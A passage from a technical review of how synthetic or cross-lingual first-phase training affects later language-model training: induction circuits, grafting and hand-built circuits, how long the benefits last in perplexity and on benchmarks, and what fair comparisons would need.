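|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18 | 33 | 45 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| German | 31 | 37 | 35 | 14 | −4 | – |
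| Turkish | 34 | 31 | 37 | 13 | −5 | – |
| Part-of-speech tags | 8 | 0 | 12 | 10 | −1 | – |
| Brackets | 5 | −5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Part-of-speech and bracket donors did better after 10 million words of second-phase training if their first phase had been shorter. The best part-of-speech donor lowered perplexity by 20% and the best bracket donor by 11%, still far less than the 45%, 35% and 37% for English, German and Turkish.

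Most of the early benefit therefore can't be knowledge of English. Although Turkish isn't related to English, the Turkish donors still had about four fifths of the English donors' advantage after 10 million words. The part-of-speech donors, which had seen English sentence structure but no English words, did worse than the Turkish ones.

After 300 million words, the English donor's advantage was within the variation between seeds. The bracket donor had overtaken it, with a perplexity of 32.2 against 32.9, and did better in every seed (p = 0.01). The English donor was ahead at 10 million words, so the ranking of the two depends on when they are compared.

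Very short first phases on natural language hurt performance. English donors trained on only 1 million words were 27% worse than the baseline after 10 million words of the second phase, and still 6% worse after 100 million. The German and Turkish equivalents were about 42% worse after 10 million words and 13% worse after 100 million.

Fittschen and colleagues don't explain this. The learning rate may have contributed, though nobody has tested this. The best rate for 1 million words of English was 0.002, four times the best rate for 100 million words. Large steps on very little data could leave the weights in a bad state. Part-of-speech donors with equally short first phases did much less harm, and their best rate was only 0.0003.

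### How an induction circuit works

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described induction heads in very small language models. An induction head works together with an attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose that the text so far is "a b c a b". The two heads predict "c" in three steps:

1. At "c", a previous-token head attends to the "b" just before it and adds a record of that token to the activations at "c". These now contain the information that the current token is "c" and that "b" came before it.
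2. At the final "b", the induction head compares the current token with the records at earlier positions. The best match is at "c", whose record is also "b".
3. The induction head attends to "c" and copies it towards the output, which raises the probability that "c" comes next.

The second step uses the first step's output, so the two heads have to be in different layers. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

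Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule applies to any tokens, so they define induction heads by a test on random ones. They repeat a random sequence and check whether the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and whether its output makes that token more likely.

Fittschen and colleagues used the attention half of this test, with sequences of 128 random tokens. They scored each head by the average share of its attention that goes to the correct token, and counted any head above 0.3 as an induction head. An untrained head scores about 0.006. To identify previous-token heads, they measured average attention to the preceding position and used a threshold of 0.5.

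The circuit they studied matches one preceding token and copies one token. It can explain how a model completes exact, short repeats, such as a name that has already appeared in an article, but not how it continues a pattern when the words are only similar.

### Why new embeddings don't destroy the circuit

An induction head has to detect that two tokens are the same, and it can do this without having seen their embeddings before. Write $e_s$ for the embedding of the current token and $e_t$ for the embedding of the token recorded at an earlier position. The head's weights combine into a matrix $M$ that gives the match score

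$$e_s^\top M e_t.$$

If $M$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is high when the two tokens are the same, because a vector always lines up with itself. Two different random vectors are nearly perpendicular. In 64 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.125, compared with 1 for identical vectors. New random embeddings therefore work almost as well as old ones. A head that had learned to match "king" with "queen" would depend on the particular vectors for these words, so a reset would destroy that connection.

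Some theory supports the idea that training leads to such general matches. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, study tasks that stay the same when the tokens are consistently renamed. They prove that if the weights of an attention-only transformer are combinations of a few elementary operations, such as matching a token with itself or moving back one position, gradient descent keeps them that way. They show only by experiment that ordinary random weights move towards such combinations.

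The circuit needs some retraining after the reset because the new output layer is random. The copied token doesn't raise the right probability until the output layer has learned to use it. This is probably one reason the English donor's advantage was larger after 10 million words than after 1 million. The induction scores also started the second phase below their full value and then rose again.

### The advantage lasts until the baseline has its own circuit

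Fittschen and colleagues followed three kinds of donor through a single second phase of 100 million words. The English donor's advantage peaked at about 30% and the part-of-speech donor's at about 17%, while these models had induction heads and the baseline did not. Most of the gap closed between about 15 and 30 million words, when the baseline formed induction heads too. By 100 million words the advantage was about 4% for English and 0% for part-of-speech tags. (These values differ a little from the earlier table, where each length of second phase was a separate run with its own learning rate.)

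The timing is close to what one would expect from other models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before induction heads appear is about

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ their length in tokens. The size of the model makes no significant difference. Fittschen and colleagues used batches of 8 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula gives about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words. The formula comes from models with a different tokenizer and mostly a different architecture, so the agreement is good.

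This explanation doesn't fit the bracket donor, which had no induction heads after the first phase and formed them no earlier than the baseline did. Its advantage peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models had induction heads, and was still about 5% after 100 million. Something else must have caused the advantage, but Fittschen and colleagues did not investigate what. Other mechanisms may also help donors with different first phases. For instance, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) attributes gains in models of up to 7 billion parameters to first-phase tasks that improve long-range retrieval.

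### What the first layer supplies

A previous-token head has to attend to the position before the current one, whatever token is there. This is hard because a head computes its attention from the activations, which depend on the tokens. The MLP in the donor's first layer removes this difficulty by adding nearly the same vector at every position, which the previous-token heads use instead of the tokens.

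The model represents positions by rotation. It divides each head's queries and keys into 32 pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by about 57 degrees per token and the slowest by less than a hundredth of a degree. If the query and the key are otherwise the same everywhere, their match score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens:

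$$\ell(\Delta)=\sum_{p=1}^{32}A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p).$$

Here $A_p$ is the strength of pair $p$, $\theta_p$ is its rotation per token, and $\varphi_p$ is a fixed shift. When $\varphi_p=\theta_p$, a pair's contribution is largest at a distance of one token.

Suppose only the eight fastest pairs contribute, each with a strength of 1. The score is then 8 for the previous token, 6.9 for the token two back and 4.3 for the token three back. The head therefore attends most to the previous token, as long as the constant is equally strong everywhere. If the constant were twice as strong two tokens back, the score there would be 13.9 and the head would attend to the wrong token.

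The slow pairs prevent this error. They hardly rotate over short distances, so they can subtract 6.9 from every score, scaled by the strength of the constant at that token. The three scores become 1.1, 0 and −2.6. Doubling the constant two tokens back leaves the score there at 0, so the previous token still wins. In the donor's strongest previous-token head, removing the fast pairs reduced its previous-token score from 0.99 to 0.08, while removing the slow pairs instead reduced it to 0.75.

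*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes a similar division in Gemma 7B, a much larger model from Google, which uses fast pairs to attend to the previous token and slow pairs mainly for content. Models that encode positions differently would need another mechanism, so they may lack this part of the circuit.

The constant doesn't come from any single neuron. Each neuron in the MLP takes two weighted sums of its input, $g\cdot x$ and $u\cdot x$, and multiplies a smoothed version of the first by the second. If $g$ and $u$ are the same and $z=g\cdot x$, the result is

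$$\frac{z^2}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is never negative. If they point in opposite directions, it is never positive. So a neuron's average output depends on how far its two sets of weights agree, even though the tokens vary.

In the donor, neurons with a positive average tend to push the activations along one shared direction. Neurons with a negative average tend to have output weights that point the opposite way, so they also push along the shared direction. In total, 2,080 of the 2,688 neurons push in this direction, and the others offset only 2% of the total. The constant is 0.38 times the size of the MLP's output, compared with 0.19 in a random network. The German, Turkish and part-of-speech donors have the same pattern.

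To check that the circuit depends on this constant, Fittschen and colleagues changed the first layer of the trained donor and measured one head of each type. They also measured the loss on the repeated part of a random sequence, which is lower if the model copies better.

| Change to the first layer | Previous-token head | Induction head | Copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
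| Remove the MLP's output | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| Replace the MLP's output with its average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Remove the attention layer's output | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

Replacing the MLP's output with its average leaves only a constant, which is enough for the previous-token head. The induction head also needs the first layer's attention. Three of that layer's heads attend almost entirely to the current token and copy its embedding at about 32 times its original size. Later heads use this copy to identify the token.

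### Grafting the circuit and re-drawing it

So far the evidence mostly shows that the circuit and the advantage appear together. Fittschen and colleagues therefore copied parts of the English donor into randomly initialized networks, re-randomized the same parts in the donor, and trained all of the networks on 30 million words. The table gives the share of the gain each network reached.

| Selected heads | Grafted alone | Grafted with the first layer | Re-drawn alone | Re-drawn with the first layer |
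|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (baseline) | 14% | 100% (intact donor) | 30% |
| Both previous-token heads | 31% | 64% | 87% | 28% |
| All four induction heads | 19% | 39% | 71% | 14% |
| All six circuit heads | 15% | 79% | 59% | 6% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 37% | 97% | 28% |

Grafting the complete circuit, including the whole first layer, preserved 79% of the gain. When the researchers re-drew the circuit but left the rest of the donor's body intact, only 6% remained, so the rest of the body evidently contributed very little without the circuit.

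The parts depend strongly on each other. The first layer alone kept 14% and the six heads alone kept 15%, so together they would keep 29% if their effects added up. Without the first layer, the previous-token heads have no suitable constant and the induction heads have no clear copy of the current token. This also explains why re-drawing the first layer removed 70% of the gain, even though grafting it alone kept only 14%.

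Even with the first layer in place, the four induction heads reached only 39% without the previous-token heads, about the same as six random heads from the same layers of the donor. The previous-token heads reached 64%, probably because a network that already has them can form new induction heads quickly.

Another reason to be careful with the 79% is that the first layer and six random heads kept 37%, so copying almost any heads that had trained with this first layer helped somewhat. Choosing the circuit's heads added another 42 percentage points. It isn't clear why the random heads helped, though some may have been nearly able to do the circuit's work.

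Re-drawing the circuit's heads but keeping the first layer removed only 41% of the gain, possibly because other heads can take over. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found such redundancy in a small two-layer transformer, where any one of three previous-token heads was enough to give at least one strong induction head above-chance accuracy. The donor also had 30 million words in which to rebuild the missing heads, and the first layer still supplied the input they depend on.

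The whole graft contains 9.7 million parameters, or 7.7% of the model. Most of these belong to the first layer, which Fittschen and colleagues copied completely. The six heads have about 1.2 million parameters, less than 1% of the model.

A single head can also be useful in a network that is compatible with it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a point in training when models temporarily do worse than chance on a particular test. Copying one head's weights from the finished model into that earlier version closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the two versions, depending on the model's size. The earlier version had started from the same initial weights, so its other layers were probably already compatible with the head.

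### Writing the circuit by hand

Grafted weights could still contain some knowledge of English along with the circuit. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit into a random network by hand. They measured properties of the donor on random tokens, such as how strongly its neurons' weights agree, and constructed new weights with similar properties without copying any of the donor's.

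The hand-built circuit has the same four parts as the donor's:

- three heads in the first layer copy the current token into a fixed set of 64 directions;
- the first layer's MLP produces the constant;
- two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one position back, and write that token into another set of directions;
- four induction heads compare the two sets of directions and copy the token at the best match.

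The parts worked before the network had any training, as these scores show.

| Part | Donor | Hand-built, before training |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy the current token | 1.00, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.45, 0.46 |
| Constant, relative to the MLP's output | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Previous-token heads | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Induction heads | 0.70 (one head) | 0.74 to 0.81 |

After 30 million words of English, the median perplexity was 70.5 for the hand-built network, 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the baseline, so the hand-built network achieved about 102% of the donor's gain over the baseline. The figures for the three individual seeds were 105%, 104% and 98%. The baseline's perplexity ranged from 86.0 to 92.4, so a difference of a few percentage points between the hand-built network and the donor is not meaningful.

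The hand-built network had never trained on any language, so the circuit's function alone can produce an advantage as large as the donor's. The researchers also kept the hand-written weights at the scale of ordinary random ones, which rules out weight size as the explanation. This control matters because Stern and colleagues found that a better choice of random weights can sometimes give a baseline the same benefit as a first phase of training.

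The result alone wouldn't prove that the donor's advantage came from the same source, because two networks can reach the same perplexity for different reasons. But re-drawing the circuit in the donor removed 94% of its gain, and the two results together make a strong case that the source was the same.

The hand-built network also did better than the German, Turkish and part-of-speech donors, none of which got below 77.9 at this stage. So the English donor's lead over them doesn't have to come from knowing English either. The other donors may have had weaker circuits or kept something from the first phase that was unhelpful for English. But the researchers tested the hand-built circuit only after 30 million words, and knowledge of English might matter more after 1 or 10 million.

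Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, so it is unknown whether the circuit also makes a model better at other things, such as following examples in a prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying patterns into ordinary pretraining text while keeping total computation fixed. They conclude that more induction-like activity is not enough to improve learning from context, because the model also has to come to depend on that activity.

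All the grafts and the hand-built circuit are modeled on one English donor in one architecture. A larger model, or one with a longer first training phase, might do the same job differently.

### The circuit's heads stay in the donor's positions

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) had already used pruning to test whether heads from the first phase remain in use. Fittschen and colleagues examined the heads' exact positions. They took one donor body of each kind, trained it three times with different embeddings, tokenizers and data orders, and recorded which of its 144 heads passed the threshold for each head type. As a control, they did the same with one random body.

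The overlap in the table is the number of heads two runs have in common divided by the number that appear in either run, averaged over the three pairs of runs.

| Starting body | Induction heads in all three runs | Positions used in any run | Overlap of induction heads | Overlap of previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Brackets | 0 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
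| English | 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

The runs from the same random body shared no induction heads. The runs from an English or part-of-speech donor had these heads in almost the same positions every time, and the donor had formed the shared heads in the first phase. An overlap of 0.83 or 0.87 corresponds to the three runs matching on every position except one.

Previous-token heads overlapped less between runs because individual runs formed additional ones. The donors' heads were still recognisable, and the previous-token scores of all 144 heads had an average correlation of at least 0.82 between pairs of runs. With the bracket donor, which had no induction heads, only one previous-token head appeared in the same position in all three runs.

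Fittschen and colleagues took these measurements at the end of the second phase, but don't state how long that phase was for this comparison. It was most likely 100 million words, the length of the runs used for the accompanying performance curves. If so, the part-of-speech donor is an especially clear case of earlier training affecting structure but not performance. Its perplexity advantage had fallen to about zero by then, but four of its induction heads were still in their original positions.

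The random control makes this better evidence than a comparison of two networks with different pasts. The three control runs also started from identical bodies and then had different embeddings and data, but their heads ended up in unrelated positions. Identical starting bodies therefore led to matching head positions only when they contained a trained circuit.

In other models trained without a donor, the positions of attention heads also differ widely between seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models that researchers use to study training. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at nearly the same time in every seed, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably.

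This need not conflict with the work of Musat and colleagues, who found that a model's initial weights determine which of several possible induction circuits it forms. Those weights include the embeddings, which differed between the control runs, as did the data order. In Musat and colleagues' simplified models, the outcome changes abruptly between neighbouring regions of initial weights, so small differences could move the heads.

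The hand-built circuit also determined where the network's induction heads formed in the second phase. An inherited position therefore shows that some structure was there at the start, but not that training produced it.

Inherited positions may not be permanent either. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the pretraining of three models with about a billion active parameters each. The overlap between the first induction heads and the final ones was only 0.29 to 0.33. In one model, the overlap was low only because new heads joined the old ones. In the other two, some of the strongest early heads stopped doing induction. These models trained on 300 billion to 5 trillion tokens, while 100 million words come to about 141 million tokens, so the part-of-speech donor's heads had comparatively little time to move.

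## How long does the influence last?

How long a short first phase of training influences a network depends on what researchers measure. In language models, skill on the first-phase data starts to fall as soon as the second phase begins. An advantage in perplexity often disappears within about a billion tokens of text, at least if the baseline starts from well-chosen random weights. Some later abilities and parts of the network's internal structure can still differ after tens of billions of tokens, although few researchers have repeated those experiments with several random seeds.

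Most of the evidence comes from studies of pre-pretraining, and researchers disagree about whether pre-pretraining helps at all. Some of the disagreement comes from treating these four quantities as one.

### Brackets and cellular automata before text

According to *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, training on crossing brackets, such as "( [ ) ]", before English can save about a third of the training tokens. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on about 30 million bracket tokens, kept all its weights, including the embeddings, and then trained it on web text. It reached the baseline's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, while the baseline needed 1.63 billion. By this measure, one bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

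In a smaller model, a first phase of random strings or of repeating sequences such as "123123" made the final loss worse than no first phase. Imitation brackets, which matched real brackets only in how often single tokens, pairs or triples occur, were less useful than them. Training on too many real brackets also did harm. The shortest of the four lengths tested, 500 updates, worked best, so the optimum could be even shorter.

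Stern and colleagues point out that the billion-parameter model's final loss was only about 0.6% lower than the baseline's, which makes its perplexity about 2% lower. This small gap is consistent with the large saving in tokens because the loss falls very slowly late in training.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a first phase that resembles language even less. Each sequence shows a 12 by 12 grid of cells changing over time, and each cell has one of ten states. A small random network calculates a cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Every sequence uses a new random network, so the language model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. After 164 million tokens, the researchers replaced the embeddings and the output layer with new random weights and kept everything else.

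They then trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 9 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity was 13.82, 5.7% lower than the baseline's 14.66. Models first trained on brackets reached 14.36, and models first trained on an equal amount of ordinary text were no better than the baseline. At 3 billion parameters, the advantage was about 6% and lasted through 98 billion tokens of text.

The saving in tokens grew during that run, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit isn't a temporary effect of the starting weights. But as the loss curve flattens, a constant gap in perplexity can be enough to make the saving grow. The constant gap is the better evidence, and it shows that the influence lasted but not that it grew.

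### Other seeds, tokenizers and languages

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested such results by repeating them with small changes. They trained models on one of four kinds of bracket data, then on about 655 million tokens of text in English or one of five other European languages. They used three model sizes and two tokenizers, and ran each combination with three seeds.

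For the smallest models, the table shows whether each combination beat the baseline with every seed. The last row shows what one would expect if every result were a coin toss.

| Tokenizer | Better with all three seeds | Mixed | Worse with all three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Coin tosses | 3 | 18 | 3 |

With the Gemma tokenizer, the results are close to chance. With the Llama tokenizer, pre-pretraining clearly helped more often than not, and data made of nested brackets of 128 types helped with every seed in all six languages. The comparison with chance is only rough because several combinations share a baseline. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations. The original finding for English therefore holds up reasonably well in small models.

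The tokenizer also changed the first phase. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so a bracket that was one token for the other model was two or three for Gemma. This may have made the matching harder for Gemma to learn.

Riazhskykh and colleagues expected languages with many crossing grammatical dependencies to benefit most from crossing brackets, but they found no stable relation. They also think longer training would not have changed which models were ahead, because the loss curves were nearly flat by the end. The flat curves are weak evidence, since the training schedule lowered the learning rate towards the end, which flattens the curve even if a model could still improve a lot.

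### The scale of the embeddings

The results of Stern and colleagues are a more serious problem for the claim about perplexity. They reproduced the 5.4% gain from one of the cellular-automata experiments, which used a model with 400 million parameters. The original code draws the initial embeddings from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing this to 0.02 lowered the baseline's perplexity by 9.0% without any first phase.

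If the original baseline had a perplexity of 100, the first phase on automata would lower it to 94.6, and smaller embeddings alone would lower it to 91.0. Combining the two was no better than smaller embeddings alone. The researchers did not retune the length of the first phase for the smaller embeddings, so the combination might still have given a small gain.

They don't explain why the scale matters so much, but the optimiser may be part of the reason. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a rate of 0.0005, an embedding value of 1 needs about 2,000 steps to change by its own size, while a value of 0.02 needs about 40. Large embeddings may also be so much larger than the outputs of an untrained transformer body that those outputs have little effect. A first phase that makes the body's weights larger would then help, whatever the data were about.

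Lee and colleagues had checked a related possibility by comparing their donor with random weights that matched some statistics of trained weights, and the donor did better. That comparison apparently concerned the attention layers, so it wouldn't have revealed a problem with the embeddings.

### More text and equal compute

Stern and colleagues tested how the benefit depends on the amount of text by training models of 336 million parameters with three schemes for the initial weights. Every network got the same text, and any training on brackets or automata came in addition to it. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, training first on either brackets or automata gave a lower loss than the best baseline. With a billion tokens, the advantage was no larger than the variation between seeds.

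This held for the scheme that gave the lowest loss with a billion tokens, but the advantage remained with the other two. How long the influence appears to last therefore depends on the quality of the baseline, because a baseline that starts badly takes longer to catch up.

The best length for the first phase also changed with the amount of text. With 50 million tokens of text, it was 500 million tokens of automata. With a billion tokens of text, it was 100 million tokens for automata and 5 million for brackets, but neither brought a clear benefit.

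Extra training uses computation that could have gone toward training on text, so the researchers also compared networks with equal compute. They measured the loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and a lower loss is better. The columns give the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Share of compute for the first phase | $1\times10^{18}$ | $3\times10^{18}$ | $9\times10^{18}$ |
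|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| 1% automata | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| 5% automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| 1% brackets | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| 5% brackets | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |

The differences are tiny. The first row shows how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. At that rate, if the first phase had no effect, losing 5% of the compute to it would give losses of about 0.9820, 0.9259 and 0.8756. The networks that spent 5% on automata or brackets did slightly worse than this in every column, so in these experiments the first phase did not improve text prediction by the end of training.

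The largest comparison used models with 881 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens. Replacing half a billion tokens of text with automata or brackets improved neither the loss nor the average score on 22 benchmarks.

Synthetic data should be most useful when text is scarce. Stern and colleagues tested this by limiting the text to 100 million tokens and letting the baseline repeat it, and the baseline did better. However, a rough calculation from model size and compute suggests that the baseline was trained on the text only about three times, and earlier work they cite found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text. The test therefore doesn't show whether synthetic data would do better than repetition with much more compute, when repeating the text further adds little.

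### Losing the first-phase skill

The same researchers measured how well a network still predicts its first-phase data during the second phase. This measurement is usually impossible after the embeddings have changed, so they used the same vocabulary in both phases. The networks spent the first 5% of their compute on automata, brackets or computer code and the rest on text. In all three cases, the loss on the first-phase data began to rise as soon as training on text began.

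Other networks were trained with the same data making up 5% of every batch throughout, and their performance on it kept improving. The forgetting was therefore caused by the schedule, not by a lack of capacity in the network. Mixing in the data also gave a slightly lower loss on text than training on it in a separate first phase, though the difference was not significant for all three kinds of data.

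Stern and colleagues suggest that this loss of skill is a sign that the useful effects of the first phase also disappear. One objection is that a model that no longer sees brackets should learn to give them a low probability, which raises the loss on brackets even if the mechanism for matching them is intact. They reply that performance on code also got worse, although code and English share most of their tokens, which shows that the network lost something specific to code. Something useful may still have remained, because a network can perform badly on old data and still relearn it unusually fast, as the speech models did with their first language.

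There is also some evidence that parts of the network stay in use. After the bracket phase, *Between Circuits and Chomsky* identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the whole network on text, and then switched off the other half. The remaining heads predicted text much better than a random half did. This fits the idea that the network reused what it had learned from brackets. But some positions in a network may matter more whatever it learns, and the paper doesn't report switching off the same heads in a baseline. In the models of Fittschen and colleagues, the heads stayed in place after the induction advantage in perplexity had almost gone, which is clearer evidence that structure can outlast performance.

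### Abilities that perplexity doesn't show

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* argues that perplexity is the wrong measure of the benefit. In the first phase of training, the model reads a list of instructions that add items to a stack or remove the most recent one, then outputs what is left. The researchers trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters on this task and then on 2.7 and 7.2 billion tokens of text, respectively. They then fine-tuned the models on questions that require several facts, using three pretraining seeds and three fine-tuning seeds for each test.

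The first phase raised the F1 score on the question set MuSiQue by up to 3.9 points. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores also rose on two other question sets, though the larger model's score hardly changed on one of them. Yet the loss on text was about the same as the baseline's for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one.

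The gains appeared on questions where each step needs the answer to the previous one, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Performance on questions that compare two independent facts, such as which of two films is older, did not improve consistently. A general improvement in training would probably have helped with both.

Small changes to the first phase also mattered. A model that had to remove the oldest item instead of the newest later answered questions worse than a model with no first phase. When the task stayed the same but the final contents appeared in random order, most of the benefit remained. All of these models had similar losses on text, so no one could have used perplexity to identify the useful task.

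To see how long the benefit lasts, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the smaller model taken from successive points in its text training. The models with a first phase did better at every point. This model's text phase ended at 2.7 billion tokens, which is past the point where the perplexity gains had vanished in the experiments by Stern and colleagues, but short by current standards.

### Why the abstract data have to come first

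*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* tests whether the stack task's position in the training order matters by inserting it after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the text. The task helped most when it came first and less when it came in the middle. After all the text, it brought no average improvement, even at the best learning rate the researchers tried. Its position shouldn't matter this much if the task simply taught a useful skill. Three additional rounds of the task during the text phase helped on two of the question sets and hurt on MuSiQue.

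These results suggest that early training influenced how the network learned from later text. That would agree with the experiments on image networks in which a small early change altered the final result much more than a late one. But a late stack phase can also damage what the model has learned from text, and the score after fine-tuning combines the two effects. A late phase on ordinary text or random sequences would help separate them.

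These experiments do not test a reset, because the main models kept all their weights between phases. The stack task used the text tokenizer's whole vocabulary, so even the embeddings and the output layer carried over. Some of the benefit could be in the embeddings, and a partial reset that included them would remove that part.

The researchers did re-draw the embeddings in a separate experiment with a very small model of about 13 million parameters. They trained it on the stack task and then on an artificial puzzle, with no text in between. The puzzle lists links between ten points in random order, and the model must name the point reached after following up to four links. The intact donor learned this quickly and almost perfectly. The two scrambled versions, one with re-drawn weights and one with shuffled weights, were only a little better than an ordinary random start, especially on long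 chains.

So the arrangement of the weights mattered for the puzzle. But nobody has trained a model from the scrambled weights on billions of tokens of text and then tested it on the natural-language questions, so weight scale might still explain part of the 3.9 points.

### After 100 billion tokens

Two other experiments ran for much longer. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on 2.5 billion tokens of synthetic data, then reinitialized the embeddings and output layer and trained on more than 100 billion tokens of educational web text. In their own version of the first phase, the model predicts the next step of a formal logic proof. The table's last column gives average accuracy on 17 small tasks, such as changing the form of a word or combining two operations on a string.

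| First phase | Final perplexity | Accuracy on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and other simple algorithms | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Logic | 11.07 | 87.4% |

Perplexity fell by less than 1% in every case. Logic and brackets reached the same perplexity, but their task scores differed by seven points. The algorithms lowered perplexity without improving task scores. These results support the claim that perplexity and task scores don't always improve together.

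These results are less convincing as evidence for the size of the benefit, because each row is a single run. The researchers also used only tasks on which at least one model with a first phase had reached 80%, which excludes any task that only the baseline mastered. On a separate grammar test, all four models improved early and finished with similar scores.

The internal differences also lasted. At the end of training, CKA between the logic model and the baseline was low in the middle layers, and lower than for the models that had started with brackets or algorithms. The logic model's activations were also concentrated in fewer directions. When Cheng and colleagues set 40% of each model's weights to zero, the logic model lost 14% of its accuracy on the tasks, while the baseline lost 25%.

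Like Mutlu's experiment, this one lacks a control for ordinary variation between runs. The researchers did train three seeds of each donor for 10 billion tokens, and the similarities among a model's own layers were consistent across seeds. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't establish what happens after 100 billion tokens.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* extends the evidence to larger models. In the main setup, the researchers first trained models on about a billion tokens of crossing brackets. They then kept all the weights and restarted only the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule before training on text. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text, scored an average of 1.6 points above the baseline across ten benchmarks with one body of text and 1.2 points above it with another. A model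 with 7 billion parameters gained 0.6 points on average over a run of 75.5 billion tokens.

In shorter runs, replacing the brackets with ordinary text changed the average by only a few tenths of a point, so the extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gains. But the gains did depend on the second phase. A model with 3 billion parameters showed no gain when that phase used one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and the researchers could not identify the reason.

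They attribute the gains to better long-range retrieval, which they measured with lists of nouns that appear twice. This explanation fits the shorter runs well, since retrieval improved in all 12 comparisons, but it fits the long runs less well. After 100 billion tokens, one model was 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks but slightly worse at repeating the lists, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed almost no change in retrieval for most of its training.

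Harmful effects can last too. Training the 3-billion-parameter model first to remove repeated items from a list lowered its average score by 7.2 points, measured over the second half of a 21-billion-token run. Nobody knows why the task was so harmful here, when a similar one had helped T5-Small in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The result shows that training on billions of tokens of text doesn't automatically erase the effects of a short first phase.

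### Where the results still conflict

Separating the four quantities removes much of the disagreement. A network can forget how to predict brackets and match the baseline's perplexity, yet still answer multi-step questions better than the baseline. Stern and colleagues find essentially no gain in perplexity after a few billion tokens, and so does *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*.

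They also allow that narrow abilities may benefit. In their own experiments, scores on some parts of the benchmarks rose and others fell, with no clear pattern. A few averages improved at the smallest compute budget, but a first phase of ordinary web text improved the same benchmark score by a similar amount, so the improvement was not specific to synthetic data.

The perplexity results for the largest automata models are harder to reconcile with theirs. A gain of 6% after 98 billion tokens is much larger than anything they found with a well-tuned baseline. If those models' embeddings were also initialized at the larger scale, much of the gain may come from correcting that choice. But nobody has repeated the 3-billion-parameter run with a smaller embedding scale, and results from 400-million-parameter models may not carry over.

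The benchmark results also conflict. An 881-million-parameter model gained nothing from brackets after 50 billion tokens, while the 3-billion-parameter models gained more than a point after 100 billion. The experiments used different benchmarks, and brackets replaced some of the smaller model's training text. Most of the long runs also used a single seed, which is a concern because their scores on the grammar test sometimes moved by more than ten points relative to the baseline. The average over ten benchmarks was much steadier and was above the baseline in all 14 measurements.

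### What a fair comparison would need

Most of these problems have fairly simple remedies, although some are expensive:

- **Initial weights.** Both networks need initial weights that suit them, including the scale of the embeddings.
- **Compute.** The baseline should get the same total compute. If text is scarce, it should be able to repeat the text often enough for repetition to stop helping.
- **A control on ordinary text.** Many experiments stop and restart the optimiser after a first phase of text. Stern and colleagues found that this restart made the final loss worse, so they recommend one continuous schedule for that control.
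- **Seeds.** With three seeds, a worthless first phase would still look consistently helpful one time in eight. Single runs can't distinguish a small lasting effect from luck.
- **Abilities.** Researchers should choose the tests before seeing the results and report all of them, because a long enough list will usually contain some improvements.
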